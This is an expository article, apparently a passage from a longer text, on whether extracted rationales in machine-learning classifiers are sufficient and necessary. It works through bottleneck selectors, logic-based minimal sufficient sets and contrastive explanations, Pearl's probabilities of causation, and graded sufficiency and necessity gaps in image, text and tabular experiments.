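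Some of the bottleneck model's errors come from texts with evidence on both sides. One reviewer of *Babe: Pig in the City* praises the original film and mentions the sequel's rave reviews, then explains at length why the sequel is a disappointment. The selector picked out praise, and the predictor classified the review as positive.

### What accuracy can't tell us about a selection

Paranjape and colleagues measured task performance and agreement with human rationales. They did not run a predictor on the omitted sentences, so we can't tell from their results whether those sentences also supported the label, as the second opinion does in the review with two reasons.

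Two models can also have the same average score, such as 65, and disagree on many individual texts. A small gap in score between the full-input model and the bottleneck model therefore doesn't establish that a rationale supports the same prediction as the whole text. Sufficiency requires the same prediction when the aim is to explain the full-input model.

Accuracy also depends little on how complete a rationale is. *Breaking Free from MMI* tested a trained predictor on the words that annotators had marked as evidence about a beer's aroma, with some of them replaced by random words from the same review. Accuracy rose quickly until about 60% of the marked words were in place, then more slowly. A selector that learns only from the predictor's error therefore gets little training signal to find the rest.

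Results at different lengths support the same conclusion. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) describes a system that uses the earlier layers of BERT as the selector and the later layers as the predictor. When it selected about 10%, 20% and 30% of a beer review, its accuracy was 85.6%, 86.3% and 87.5% for appearance, and 92.6%, 90.4% and 90.1% for palate. Tripling the length changed accuracy by less than three points. Agreement with human rationales for appearance, again measured as F1, rose from 70.0 to 89.0 and then fell to 72.9.

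In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025), a predictor learned to classify beer reviews from a random 10% of their words and reached about 95% accuracy in training. The same words carried little sentiment, and a predictor trained on full reviews got only about 58% right from them. The paper concludes that accuracy is a poor measure of a rationale. But the 95% accuracy did not carry over to new reviews, so the experiment is mainly evidence against using accuracy on the training data.

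### Smaller models lose more

Dai and Goebel measured the loss in accuracy for models of three sizes, with ten random seeds for each result. For IMDB film reviews, they used BERT models and aimed to keep about 10% of the text. For the small photographs in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they used vision transformers, which divide each picture into 196 patches, and aimed to keep 15% of the patches. They sorted the CIFAR-100 pictures into 20 broad categories instead of the usual 100. They trained their selector to minimize the prediction error plus a penalty on the squared difference between the actual and target lengths, without an information bottleneck.

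To reduce this loss of accuracy, the small student model learns from both the true labels and the larger teacher model. For each word or patch, one loss term pulls the student's selection probability towards the teacher's. Another does the same for the label probabilities. The student's own training loss has a weight of 0.3, and the imitation terms have a combined weight of 0.7. The temperature starts high, which makes the teacher's selections less definite, and falls during training until the selections are nearly yes or no.

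The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Model | Full input | Rationale only | Rationale only, with a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Base (teacher) | 91.4 | 91.2 | – |
| IMDB | Small | 88.9 | 88.1 | 90.6 |
| IMDB | Mini | 87.7 | 86.3 | 89.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Base (teacher) | 98.4 | 96.4 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Small | 98.1 | 88.9 | 96.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny | 96.8 | 79.7 | 93.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Base (teacher) | 94.7 | 83.0 | – |
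| CIFAR-100 | Small | 94.4 | 77.9 | 84.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny | 90.3 | 64.5 | 77.7 |

For film reviews, a tenth of the text is almost enough. The largest model lost 0.2 points of accuracy, which is less than the variation between seeds. Accuracy falls more on pictures, and most on the finer categories of CIFAR-100. The small and large vision models are almost equally accurate on full CIFAR-10 pictures, but the small one loses 9.2 points when it has to select patches and the large one loses 2.0. With a target of 5% of the patches, the tiny model's accuracy fell by 33.4 points to 63.4%. With a target of 45%, it was still 3.3 points below its accuracy on full pictures.

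The students recovered most of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about half or less on CIFAR-100. On IMDB they were more accurate than their full-input versions, but those versions were trained without a teacher. With one, they might have improved as much.

On CIFAR-10, students that imitated only the teacher's selections reached 96.7% and 93.0% accuracy, almost the full benefit of the teaching. Students that imitated only its predictions reached 70.2% and 65.0%, well below the 88.9% and 79.7% that the same models reached with no teacher. Like the results with human-marked sentences, this suggests that small models struggle mainly to find the right parts of the input, and can use them well once they have them.

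Dai and Goebel prefer to judge rationales by accuracy at a fixed length rather than by agreement with people, since a model may rely on something people wouldn't mark. For example, a model diagnosing cancer may use the name of the hospital, which no doctor would mark. But this measure doesn't test the parts of the input that the rationale omits.

### Predicting from the full input

A model can avoid much of the loss in accuracy by predicting from the full text and producing a rationale alongside the prediction. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) compares such a model with an ordinary classifier and several select-then-predict systems. On film reviews, the model had an F1 of 97.5, the classifier 96.5, and the select-then-predict systems between 93.0 and 95.5. On a harder task, matching abstracts to ten hypotheses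 about invasive species, the model scored 77.7, the classifier 77.6, and the select-then-predict systems between 61.8 and 75.3. Brinner and Zarrieß attribute their model's small lead over the classifier to chance.

Even this arrangement can reduce accuracy, because one network has to both predict and select. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) presents a network that predicts from the full input and selects a part of it. Training changes everything outside the selection and rewards the network for keeping its prediction. Accuracy fell by about 0.9 points on IMDB, with selections averaging 29% or 50% of the text, depending on how training altered the rest. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, accuracy fell by 4.7 points, with selections averaging 0.46% of the picture.

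That last selection is tiny because the test was lenient. In the main image experiments, the pixels outside the selection changed only slightly, so most of the picture was still visible. On handwritten digits, the selections in this test covered 1.4% of the pixels and accuracy rose by 0.15 points. When all other pixels were set to zero during training, the selections grew to 23.7% and accuracy fell by 1.26 points, so a rationale's length is hard to interpret without knowing what happened to the rest of the input.

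Predicting from the full input also gives up the guarantee that the prediction depends only on the rationale.

### Shortening an explanation that a model writes

Language models often write long explanations for their answers. In *The Sufficiency-Conciseness Trade-off in LLM Self-Explanation from an Information Bottleneck Perspective*, Zahedzadeh and Bahrak (2026) studied how much these could be shortened. Seven models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek V3.1, answered 2,590 multiple-choice science questions from the ARC-Challenge dataset and explained their answers. Each model then rewrote its explanations under nine length limits, which cut them by 10% to 90%. The researchers repeated the experiment in Persian translation.

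A small model, Qwen3 1.7B, then read each explanation and chose among the four answers. Zahedzadeh and Bahrak define sufficiency as the probability that this model gives to the correct answer. They use the bottleneck to think about the trade-off, but don't train on it or calculate mutual information.

This differs from extracting a rationale because the scorer receives the question and the options as well as the explanation. Without any explanation, it answered 71.2% of the English questions correctly. Unlike an extract, a written explanation can also add facts that the question doesn't contain.

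With full explanations, accuracy in English rose to between 85.0% and 90.7%, depending on which model wrote them. Accuracy declined as the explanations got shorter. After a 90% cut, it was still above 84% with explanations from DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini, but below 75% with those from Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Small 3.1, not far above the score with no explanation. The decline was steeper in Persian.

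High accuracy after a 90% cut doesn't prove that the shortened explanation kept the reasoning. Zahedzadeh and Bahrak masked option letters and exact copies of the answers, but a short explanation could still reveal the answer in different words.

The sufficiency scores are harder to interpret than the accuracy figures. In Persian, with no explanation, the scorer was right 47.9% of the time but gave the correct answer an average probability of 72.8%. Whenever it ranked a wrong answer first, the correct one had a probability of at most 50%, so the average could not exceed 73.9%. To reach 72.8%, the scorer would have to give the correct answer a probability near 100% whenever it was right and near 50% whenever it was wrong. That is implausible, and the two figures may come from different calculations. Relative to this baseline, full Persian explanations from Cohere Command R and Mistral Small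 3.1 lowered sufficiency to 66.1% and 71.6%, even though they raised accuracy to 69.2% and 75.0%.

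## Must a sufficient rationale also be necessary?

A sufficient rationale need not be necessary. In the film review with two reasons, either sentence of praise is sufficient on its own, so neither is necessary. We can prove the point using classifiers with two or three yes-or-no inputs, because we can check every case.

### Three small classifiers

Suppose every input is 0 or 1, and all of them are 1 in the case we want to explain. A set of inputs is sufficient if holding them at 1 guarantees the output, whatever values the other inputs take. The set is necessary if holding only the other inputs at 1 doesn't guarantee the output.

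An OR classifier outputs 1 if at least one of its two inputs is 1. Holding either input at 1 guarantees an output of 1. As in the film review, each input is therefore sufficient, but neither is necessary because the other guarantees the same output without it.

A sufficient rationale need not be necessary. An OR classifier outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, so when both are 1, either is sufficient and neither is necessary. A necessary rationale need not be sufficient either. An AND classifier outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so each is necessary, but neither is sufficient because the other could be 0.

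A majority classifier with three inputs outputs 1 if at least two of them are 1. When all three are 1, any pair is sufficient, because the third input can't change the output. Any pair is also necessary, because the third input alone doesn't guarantee the output, which flips if both inputs in the pair change to 0. An explanation that names inputs 1 and 2 is therefore correct, but input 3 matters just as much, and changing any single input leaves the output at 1. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) uses this classifier, with a fourth input that it ignores, as an example of a decision with no necessary features.

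### Three claims that "necessary" can make

The majority example is confusing because "necessary" can mean that changing the rationale can change the prediction, that the rest of the input doesn't support the prediction, or that every sufficient set contains each part of the rationale. The rationale {1, 2} is necessary in the first two senses, since changing inputs 1 and 2 flips the majority and input 3 alone doesn't support it. It isn't necessary in the third sense, because {2, 3} is sufficient without input 1 and {1, 3} is sufficient without input 2.

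For these small classifiers, the claim about changes and the claim about the complement always agree. If the complement doesn't guarantee the output, some change to the rationale changes the output, and vice versa. In text the two claims can disagree, because removing a sentence usually leaves a blank, a milder change than inserting a sentence with the opposite meaning. For example, a classifier might answer "positive" only if sentences of praise outnumber sentences of blame. If a review has two sentences of praise and none of blame, blanking one still leaves more praise than blame, so the complement supports "positive". Replacing it with a sentence of blame produces a tie, and the prediction changes.

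For a single input, all three claims agree in the logical setting. Huang and colleagues prove that an input belongs to every minimal sufficient set exactly when the other inputs together are not sufficient. One test therefore decides whether an input is necessary. It is much harder to decide whether an input is *relevant*, meaning that it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. Even for classifiers in which raising an input never lowers the output, this problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Removing one input at a time takes little computation, but under OR and majority it identifies no inputs, even though every input is relevant.

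### Minimal sufficient sets and minimal changes

If one sentence guarantees a prediction, so does that sentence with any others added. Researchers who study explanations through logic therefore look for minimal sufficient sets, which no longer guarantee the prediction if any part is removed. In *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018), Shih, Choi and Darwiche named these sets PI-explanations, after the prime implicants of Boolean logic. Later papers call them abductive explanations or sufficient reasons. The same decision can have minimal sets of different lengths.

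In one of their examples, a classifier decides on university admission from four yes-or-no features: work experience, a first application, a pass in the entrance exam and good grades. It admits applicants whose estimated probability of admission is at least 50%. For a student with all four features, there are three minimal sufficient sets:

- work experience and good grades
- work experience, a first application and the exam
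- a first application, the exam and good grades

No feature is in all three, so the student would still get in after losing any one of them.

Real data can produce many more minimal sufficient sets. Shih and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the party of US House members from 16 votes. For one Republican they found 30 such sets, the shortest of which contain nine votes. The nine votes in any of these shortest sets determine the prediction, whatever the other seven votes were. Under a weaker test, where the remaining yes-votes turn into no-votes and the original no-votes stay the same, three yes-votes are enough.

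*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) relates minimal sufficient sets to *contrastive explanations*, which are minimal sets of inputs such that changing only those inputs can change the prediction. A *hitting set* for a family of sets shares at least one member with every set in the family. The paper proves that the minimal sufficient sets for a decision are the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, and vice versa.

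Ignatiev and colleagues derive this from an older theorem about diagnosing faults, but it also has a short direct proof. Take a sufficient set S and a set C of inputs that can be changed to alter the prediction. S and C must overlap, because otherwise we could alter the prediction by changing C while holding S fixed, and S would not be sufficient. So a sufficient set hits every contrastive explanation. Conversely, if S hits every contrastive explanation, the inputs outside S don't contain a complete one, so no change outside S can alter the prediction, which makes S sufficient. The same argument with the roles reversed proves the other half.

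For the three small classifiers, with all inputs equal to 1, the sets are as follows.

| Classifier | Minimal sufficient sets | Contrastive explanations | Inputs in every sufficient set |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | {1}, {2} | {1, 2} | none |
| AND | {1, 2} | {1}, {2} | 1 and 2 |
| Majority of three | {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} | {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} | none |

We have to change both inputs to change the output of OR, but changing either one is enough for AND. The majority classifier has the same pairs in both columns because any two pairs of its three inputs overlap, and no single input is in all three pairs.

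The theorem also shows how the student with all four features could have been rejected. The minimal hitting sets of the three sufficient sets are five pairs: work experience with any one of the other features, and good grades with either the exam or the first application. For instance, the estimated probability of admission falls from 99.7% to 29% without work experience and the exam. The only other pair is the exam and the first application, and the probability is still 91% without them.

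*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) notes that an input belongs to some minimal sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some contrastive explanation. In the film review, the sentence about the running time belongs to no set of either kind. Requiring minimality therefore excludes this sentence, which would otherwise count as necessary as part of the entire review.

### When the two notions meet

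A sufficient rationale is not necessary exactly when its complement contains another sufficient set. Under OR, input 1 is not necessary because its complement, input 2, is also sufficient. In the majority classifier, any two sufficient sets overlap, so every sufficient set is necessary as a whole, even though no single input is. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) makes a similar point about models with continuous outputs, where a sufficient set can be unnecessary because important features remain in its complement.

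Every part of a minimal sufficient set M is individually necessary if and only if M is the only minimal sufficient set. If M is the only one, we can drop parts from any sufficient set until no more can be removed without making it insufficient, and what remains must be M. So every sufficient set contains M, and removing any member of M from the input makes it insufficient. Conversely, if every sufficient set contains M, any other minimal sufficient set would contain M plus something extra, so it wouldn't be minimal.

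*On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) illustrates the difference with two applicants. Its classifier admits people who passed an entrance exam and also have good grades, work experience or an earlier application. Susan passed the exam and has good grades, but has no work experience and is applying for the first time. Her only minimal sufficient set is the exam and the grades, so we can say the classifier admitted her because of those two features. Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but doesn't have good grades. He has two minimal sufficient sets, the exam with the earlier application and the exam with the work experience, and only the exam is in both.

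For Greg, the condition that is both sufficient and necessary contains an "or": he passed the exam, and he has either applied before or worked. Darwiche and Hirth call this the *complete reason*. An extractive rationale can't express that "or". If it highlights both sentences of praise in the film review, a reader can't tell whether the prediction depends on both or whether either alone would be enough.

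The term "necessary reason" has two definitions, which makes this harder to follow. Darwiche and Hirth (2020) say that a decision has a necessary reason only if it has a single sufficient reason. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (Darwiche and Ji, 2022) uses the term for every contrastive explanation. For OR with both inputs at 1, there is no necessary reason in the 2020 sense, but {1, 2} is one in the 2022 sense.

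Even when each part of a rationale is necessary, some changes to the rationale can leave the prediction the same. Darwiche and Hirth describe a classifier that outputs 1 if its third input is 1 and its first two inputs are equal. When all three are 1, each is necessary, because changing any one of them gives 0. But changing the first two together leaves the output at 1, for a different reason. Features with more than two values cause a similar problem. Darwiche and Ji describe an applicant who is rejected with a medium grade average and a failed essay. The applicant would be admitted with a passing essay and high grades, but still rejected with a passing essay and low grades.

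These definitions also assume that inputs can vary independently. Suppose the second input of an AND classifier is always a copy of the first. Holding either at 1 then guarantees the output, because the other must be 1 too. Each is sufficient and neither is necessary, as under OR, although the classifier hasn't changed. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, show that ignoring such constraints can produce a huge number of redundant explanations. They filter these out by comparing which cases each one covers.

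### Probabilities of sufficiency and necessity

Judea Pearl's probabilities of causation replace the yes-or-no answers with frequencies. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, write them as

suf(x, y) = P(yₓ | x′, y′) and nec(x, y) = P(y′ₓ′ | x, y).

A prime marks absence, and a subscript marks an intervention. The probability of sufficiency is how often introducing the cause would produce the outcome in cases where both are absent. The probability of necessity is how often removing the cause would remove the outcome in cases where both are present.

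Watson and colleagues also propose their own measures, which they compare to the precision and recall of a classifier. The probability of sufficiency is how often the outcome occurs when a factor is present, and the probability of necessity is how often the factor is present when the outcome occurs. If every input is an independent fair coin flip, the four measures for input 1 are as follows.

| Classifier | Pearl's sufficiency | Pearl's necessity | Precision | Recall |
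|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| AND | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Majority of three | 2/3 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

The necessity of 1/2 under OR is an average over the cases where input 1 is 1. In half of them, input 2 is 0, and removing input 1 changes the output. In the other half, input 2 is also 1, and removing input 1 leaves the output unchanged. A sentence can therefore have a fairly high probability of necessity across many reviews and still make no difference to the output for the review we are trying to explain.

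The recall measure can also score several alternative reasons together. In the majority classifier, inputs 1 and 2 are both 1 in only half of the cases with an output of 1. In every such case, however, both inputs in at least one of the three pairs are 1. The full list of pairs, which is again the complete reason, therefore has a necessity of 1, although each pair has only 1/2. The algorithm of Watson and colleagues accordingly returns a list of minimal sufficient sets, with one necessity score for the whole list.

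A neural network that classifies film reviews wrongly labelled the text "read book forget movie" as positive. The words "read", "forget" and "movie" were sufficient for that prediction, and replacing any one of them with "plate" made it negative. As with AND, there is a single minimal sufficient set, so each part of it is necessary.

Another text, which the network correctly classified as negative, doesn't fit the theory. Keeping only "choose" or only "even", and replacing every other word with a marker for unknown words, still gave a negative prediction. If each word guaranteed the prediction, replacing one would make no difference while the other remained. But replacing only "even" made the prediction positive. The hitting-set theorem requires a sufficient set to guarantee the prediction whatever replaces the other words. The test of sufficiency had tried only one replacement, and the network's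 response to "choose" depended on the words around it.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy Explanation*, adapt Pearl's probabilities to select-then-predict systems. For each selected part, they consider the probability that the label would be right with the current selection and wrong if the selector dropped only that part. The score is the geometric mean of these probabilities, so a single zero makes it zero. If dropped inputs count as 0, selecting both inputs of OR scores 0, because either input alone still gives the right label, while selecting only one scores 1. In the majority classifier, selecting two inputs scores 1 and selecting all three scores 0.

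The highest scores therefore go to minimal sufficient sets. Each part of the rationale must be necessary for it to be sufficient, but the text left out doesn't affect the score. This suits Zhang and colleagues' aim of excluding text that merely correlates with the real reason, such as comments on a beer's palate when the rating is for aroma. In a simulation with two real causes and a noisy copy of one of them, adding the copy barely changed accuracy, but the two causes alone scored highest.

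### What a bottleneck does with a second reason

An ideal information bottleneck also prefers a single reason when two would do. Let s₁ and s₂ be the two sentences of praise or blame in a film review, and compare a selector that always keeps s₁ with one that always keeps both. Because neither selector's choice varies from text to text, the information that the rationale carries about the text is just the entropy of the selected sentences. Adding s₂ raises I(X; Z) from H(s₁) to

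H(s₁) + H(s₂ | s₁).

It raises the information about the label by I(s₂; Y | s₁), which is what s₂ reveals about the verdict to someone who already knows s₁. With β multiplying the label term, as in the 1999 formula, adding s₂ is worthwhile only if

β I(s₂; Y | s₁) > H(s₂ | s₁).

If s₁ already determines the verdict, the left side is zero. The right side is positive unless s₁ also determines the exact wording of s₂. So the objective drops s₂, however large β is.

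Suppose the verdicts are evenly split, and each sentence has 16 equally likely wordings for a positive verdict and 16 different ones for a negative verdict. One sentence contains 5 bits of information, 1 for the verdict and 4 for the wording. The second adds 4 bits, all about wording. Keeping nothing scores 0, keeping one sentence scores 5 − β, and keeping both scores 9 − β. The lowest score is best, so if β is above 5, keeping either sentence alone is the best of these choices. The other sentence stays in the complement and still determines the verdict.

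Even without the compression term, selecting the second sentence would reduce the loss very little. In an example from *Breaking Free from MMI*, a comment says that the food is delicious and that the writer likes it very much. Either half is enough to show a positive opinion. Suppose that each half adds 3 to the log-odds that the comment is positive, starting from even odds. Selecting the first half reduces the cross-entropy from 0.693 to 0.049 nats, and adding the second reduces it by only another 0.046.

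If s₂ repeats s₁ word for word, then H(s₂ | s₁) is zero, and the ideal objective gives the same score to keeping one copy or both, even though only keeping both removes the evidence from the complement. A length limit does distinguish between the two choices, because the second copy takes a place that another sentence could have filled. So does the KL penalty of Paranjape and colleagues, which counts sentences instead of information.

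That penalty can therefore lead to a different selection from the ideal objective. Take a review of ten sentences, two of which each settle an evenly split verdict while the other eight are irrelevant. If blanks reveal nothing about the verdict, the predictor has to guess only when the mask drops both decisive sentences. The part of the loss that depends on them is

0.693 (1 − θ₁)(1 − θ₂) + β [KL(θ₁ ‖ π) + KL(θ₂ ‖ π)].

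With π = 0.2 and β = 1, the loss is lowest when the model selects each of the two reasons with probability about 0.29 and each irrelevant sentence with probability 0.2. At test time the model keeps the two highest-ranked sentences out of ten, so the rationale includes both reasons and the other eight sentences contain no information about the verdict.

With β = 0.1, the penalty is weaker, and at the minimum one decisive sentence has a probability of about 0.98 and the other about 0.22. The second sentence is almost useless to the predictor when the first is nearly always present. In theory, the second still ranks just above the irrelevant sentences, but in a trained network a small error could rank one of them above it.

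A larger π lets the rationale include more sentences. At 0.40, the value Paranjape and colleagues used for film reviews, both reasons fit, along with two irrelevant sentences. But if five sentences are each enough to determine the verdict, at least one must be left out, and the verdict can still be predicted from the complement. The same π can therefore produce a necessary rationale for one review and an unnecessary one for another.

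## How different are sufficient and necessary parts of an input in trained models?

A trained network outputs a probability, and removing part of its input may lower that probability without changing the decision. Bharti, Yi and Sulam therefore define degrees of sufficiency and necessity in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*. In their image experiments, the necessary part was larger than the sufficient part and roughly contained it.

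### Two gaps

A network needs a complete input, so something has to fill the place of whatever we remove. Bharti and colleagues keep a selected set of parts S at its actual values, draw the other parts at random from a chosen *reference distribution*, and average the model's outputs. This gives the *average restricted prediction*

f_S(x) = E[f(x_S, X_Sᶜ)],

where x_S is the kept part and X_Sᶜ is the random filling for the complement. If S is empty, the whole input is random, and the average is the baseline f_∅. With these averages they define

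sufficiency gap = |f(x) − f_S(x)| and necessity gap = |f_Sᶜ(x) − f_∅|.

A set S is ε-sufficient if its sufficiency gap is at most ε. Keeping a sufficient set preserves the original output. S is ε-necessary if its necessity gap is at most ε, and removing a necessary set returns the output to the baseline.

When both inputs to the OR classifier are 1 and the reference is fair coin flips, the output is 1 and the baseline is 0.75, because three of the four possible input pairs give 1. Keeping only the first input guarantees an output of 1, so its sufficiency gap is 0. Removing it leaves the second input, which also guarantees 1, so the first input's necessity gap is 0.25, the full distance from the output to the baseline.

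For AND, the baseline is 0.25, the average output when both inputs are random. When one input is kept at 1 and the other is random, the average output is 0.5, so the sufficiency gap is 0.5 and the necessity gap is 0.25.

| Classifier | Selected set | Sufficiency gap | Necessity gap | Distance from output to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | one input | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| AND | one input | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
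| Majority of three | two inputs | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The necessity gap is the same in every row, so it means little until we compare it with the distance in the last column. The table also shows that the graded definition is stricter than the logical one. In logic, each input of AND is necessary because the other can't guarantee the output alone. But the other input still raises the average output from 0.25 to 0.5, and the graded definition requires that it not raise the average at all.

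To look for sets that are both sufficient and necessary, Bharti and colleagues limit the size of S and minimize

α × sufficiency gap + (1 − α) × necessity gap.

The weighted sum includes only the sufficiency gap at α = 1 and only the necessity gap at α = 0. If the sum is ε, the sufficiency gap is at most ε/α and the necessity gap is at most ε/(1 − α). One of these bounds is weak when α is close to 0 or 1. For example, with α = 0.9 and a sum of 0.05, the necessity gap could still be 0.5.

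The paper also connects this weighted sum to the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that credits each player with its average contribution to a result. Here the players are the rationale and its complement, and the result is closeness to the original output. The paper states that, for any α, the rationale's Shapley value is at least the distance to the baseline minus the weighted sum. The proof covers only α = 1/2, and OR is a counterexample for larger values. Adding input 1 to an empty selection brings the average output 0.25 closer to the original, while adding input 1 to input 2 brings it no closer, so input 1's Shapley value is 0.125. The stated bound is also 0.125 at α = 1/2, but at α = 0.9 it is 0.225, which is higher than the Shapley value.

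### How large must a set be to do both?

Suppose that one set of τ₁ parts is ε-sufficient and another set of τ₂ parts is ε-necessary. Bharti and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, some set is both, and that it has at least max(τ₁, τ₂) parts but fewer than τ₁ + τ₂. The first condition is that ε is less than half the distance from the output to the baseline. The second is that every larger set containing the sufficient set is also ε-sufficient, which they call *super-sufficiency*, and that every larger set containing the necessary set is also ε-necessary.

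The union of the sufficient set and the necessary set is both sufficient and necessary because it contains both sets. It has fewer than τ₁ + τ₂ parts because the two sets must overlap. If they didn't, removing the necessary set would leave the whole sufficient set in place. The average prediction from the remaining parts would then be within ε of both the original output and the baseline, which is impossible when the output and baseline are more than 2ε apart.

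For OR, input 1 is sufficient and both inputs together are necessary, so the union has two parts. In general, the proof shows that the union works but doesn't rule out a smaller set.

Trained networks can break the second condition. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) looked for small sets of pixels that keep a classifier's label when all other pixels are set to 0. They found such a set in a photograph of a ladybird, but adding at most 20 more of its pixels changed the label to "eft", a young newt, even though the classifier labelled the full photograph correctly.

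Across three networks and three datasets, sufficient sets averaged about 4% of the image. Sets that were also necessary and reproduced the original confidence took up about 53%. A set is "necessary" here if masking it changes the label. Much of the difference may come from requiring equal confidence. In a photograph of a washbasin, a tiny set of pixels kept the label with a confidence of 0.04, compared with 0.6 for the full image. Under the graded definition, that set has a sufficiency gap of 0.56, so it is hardly sufficient.

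### Brain scans and smiling faces

Bharti and colleagues tested their definitions on a network that detects bleeding in CT scans of the brain. They optimized a mask for each scan over 1,000 steps, penalizing large or patchy masks. They replaced removed pixels with those of the average training image.

In the scans shown, the sufficient masks marked one or two haemorrhages but never all of them. The necessary masks covered at least part of every haemorrhage, and sometimes all of it. In one patient with several haemorrhages in both frontal lobes, the sufficient mask marked only those on the left, while the necessary mask marked both sides. One haemorrhage was enough for the prediction, and the others remained as evidence, as with the two sentences of praise in the film review. Masks trained for both properties at once, with α = 0.5, looked almost the same as the necessary ones. We expect this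 from the theorem when the necessary set contains the sufficient one.

Removing a necessary mask did not reverse the diagnosis, however. With all the bleeding masked in the patient described above, the network still gave a score of about 0.64, because that is its score for the average image. This counts as a haemorrhage at the usual cut-off of 0.5. The mask was necessary only in the sense that the rest of the scan added nothing to the baseline. A baseline this high also restricts the theorem to small values of ε. Scores can't exceed 1, so they can be at most 0.36 above the baseline, and ε has to be below 0.18.

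Their other image experiment used a network that recognizes smiles in photographs of celebrities with about 94% accuracy. This time they trained one model to produce sufficient masks for all faces and another to produce necessary masks. The sufficient masks selected only the mouth. They then used a diffusion model, which generates realistic images, to redraw whatever they removed. When they kept the mouth and redrew the rest, the network still predicted a smile, so the mouth was sufficient. It was not necessary, because when they kept the rest and redrew the mouth, the new mouth was also smiling and the prediction stayed the same.

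The necessary masks mainly added the dimples and eyes. When all of these were redrawn, half of the new faces had no smile, and the network predicted no smile for them. If about half of the faces in the collection smile, this is the baseline the definition requires.

Bharti and colleagues say the necessary masks are larger because they have to include extra evidence. The training settings may also have contributed, since the penalty for mask size was ten times as strong for the sufficient masks as for the necessary ones. The penalties were equal for the brain scans, so this objection doesn't apply there.

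### Do standard explanation methods find necessary parts?

Most attribution methods give every pixel a score, and a threshold turns the scores into a mask. Bharti and colleagues measured the sufficiency and necessity gaps for several popular methods, including Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP, on 20 scans and 100 smiling faces. Many of the masks were sufficient, although on the scans this was true only at thresholds below about 0.1. None of the standard methods reliably found necessary sets. The masks that did were trained to minimize the necessity gap, so their success is unsurprising. The standard methods' failure is more informative because users often assume that a highlighted region contains everything the model relied on.

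Training for sufficiency alone can produce a fairly necessary selection, but it doesn't ensure one. *Beyond Sufficiency* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares three explanations of one epilepsy recording, each of which selects half of the time steps and preserves the prediction. Removing the selected steps lowered the classifier's confidence by 0.001 for TimeX, by 0.514 for TimeX++, which trains with an information bottleneck and no necessity term, and by 0.740 for the paper's own method, which trains for necessity.

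The two goals also favour different features in tabular data. Bharti and colleagues used a linear model of artificial data and a random forest that predicts whether Californians earn more than $50,000, each with ten features. For 100 new cases per model, they found the best sets of at most three, six and nine features, and measured how much each set differed from the purely necessary one as α rose.

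With three features, the selection changed steadily. With six, it changed sharply as soon as sufficiency received any weight, then more slowly. Some sets may have been almost equally necessary, in which case even a small weight on sufficiency could decide between them. With nine, the linear model's selection barely changed until α passed 0.8, while the income model's changed steadily. Two sets of nine features out of ten can differ by at most one feature, so any change at this size is small.

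### Explaining a region instead of one input

An extractive rationale can't express "or", as the two sentences of praise showed. A region of possible inputs can. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, look for an input region A and an output region B such that inputs inside A give outputs in B, and inputs outside A don't. They score a pair of regions by

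PNS(A, B) = P(f(X) ∈ B | X ∈ A) × P(f(X) ∉ B | X ∉ A).

The first factor measures sufficiency and the second measures necessity. The name comes from Pearl's probability of necessity and sufficiency. For the OR of two fair coin flips, let B be the event that the output is 1. If A is the event that the first input is 1, the factors are 1 and 1/2, so the score is 1/2. If A is the event that at least one input is 1, both factors are 1, so the score is 1.

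For numerical data, the method draws a curved boundary around A, defined by

xᵀWx + vᵀx + b ≤ 0,

which allows shapes such as ellipses. A mask with values between 0 and 1 selects the features that define the region. Because hard boundaries give no useful gradients, training replaces "inside" and "outside" with degrees of membership, then adjusts the boundary, the mask and, if desired, B to raise the score. Each trial input takes its selected features from one person or object in the data and its other features from another. Averaging over many such combinations keeps the unselected features from deciding the result.

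Chen and colleagues compared the method with 17 others on small neural networks for four classification tasks. They fixed B as a high output, usually from 0.8 to 1. The table gives average scores on new data.

| Task | Sufficiency | Necessity | PNS | Best PNS of the other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisonous mushrooms | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.966 |
| Serious late payments | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.881 |
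| Phishing websites | 0.966 | 0.984 | 0.950 | 0.893 |
| German credit risk | 0.882 | 0.861 | 0.750 | 0.720 |

The lead on German credit is no larger than the variation between runs. The comparison also favours the new method because it trains on the same score used to rank the methods. Six of its competitors select features rather than regions, so Chen and colleagues had to build a box around typical values of those features. When they tried other shapes in their own method, the curved boundary scored best or nearly best on the two datasets they used.

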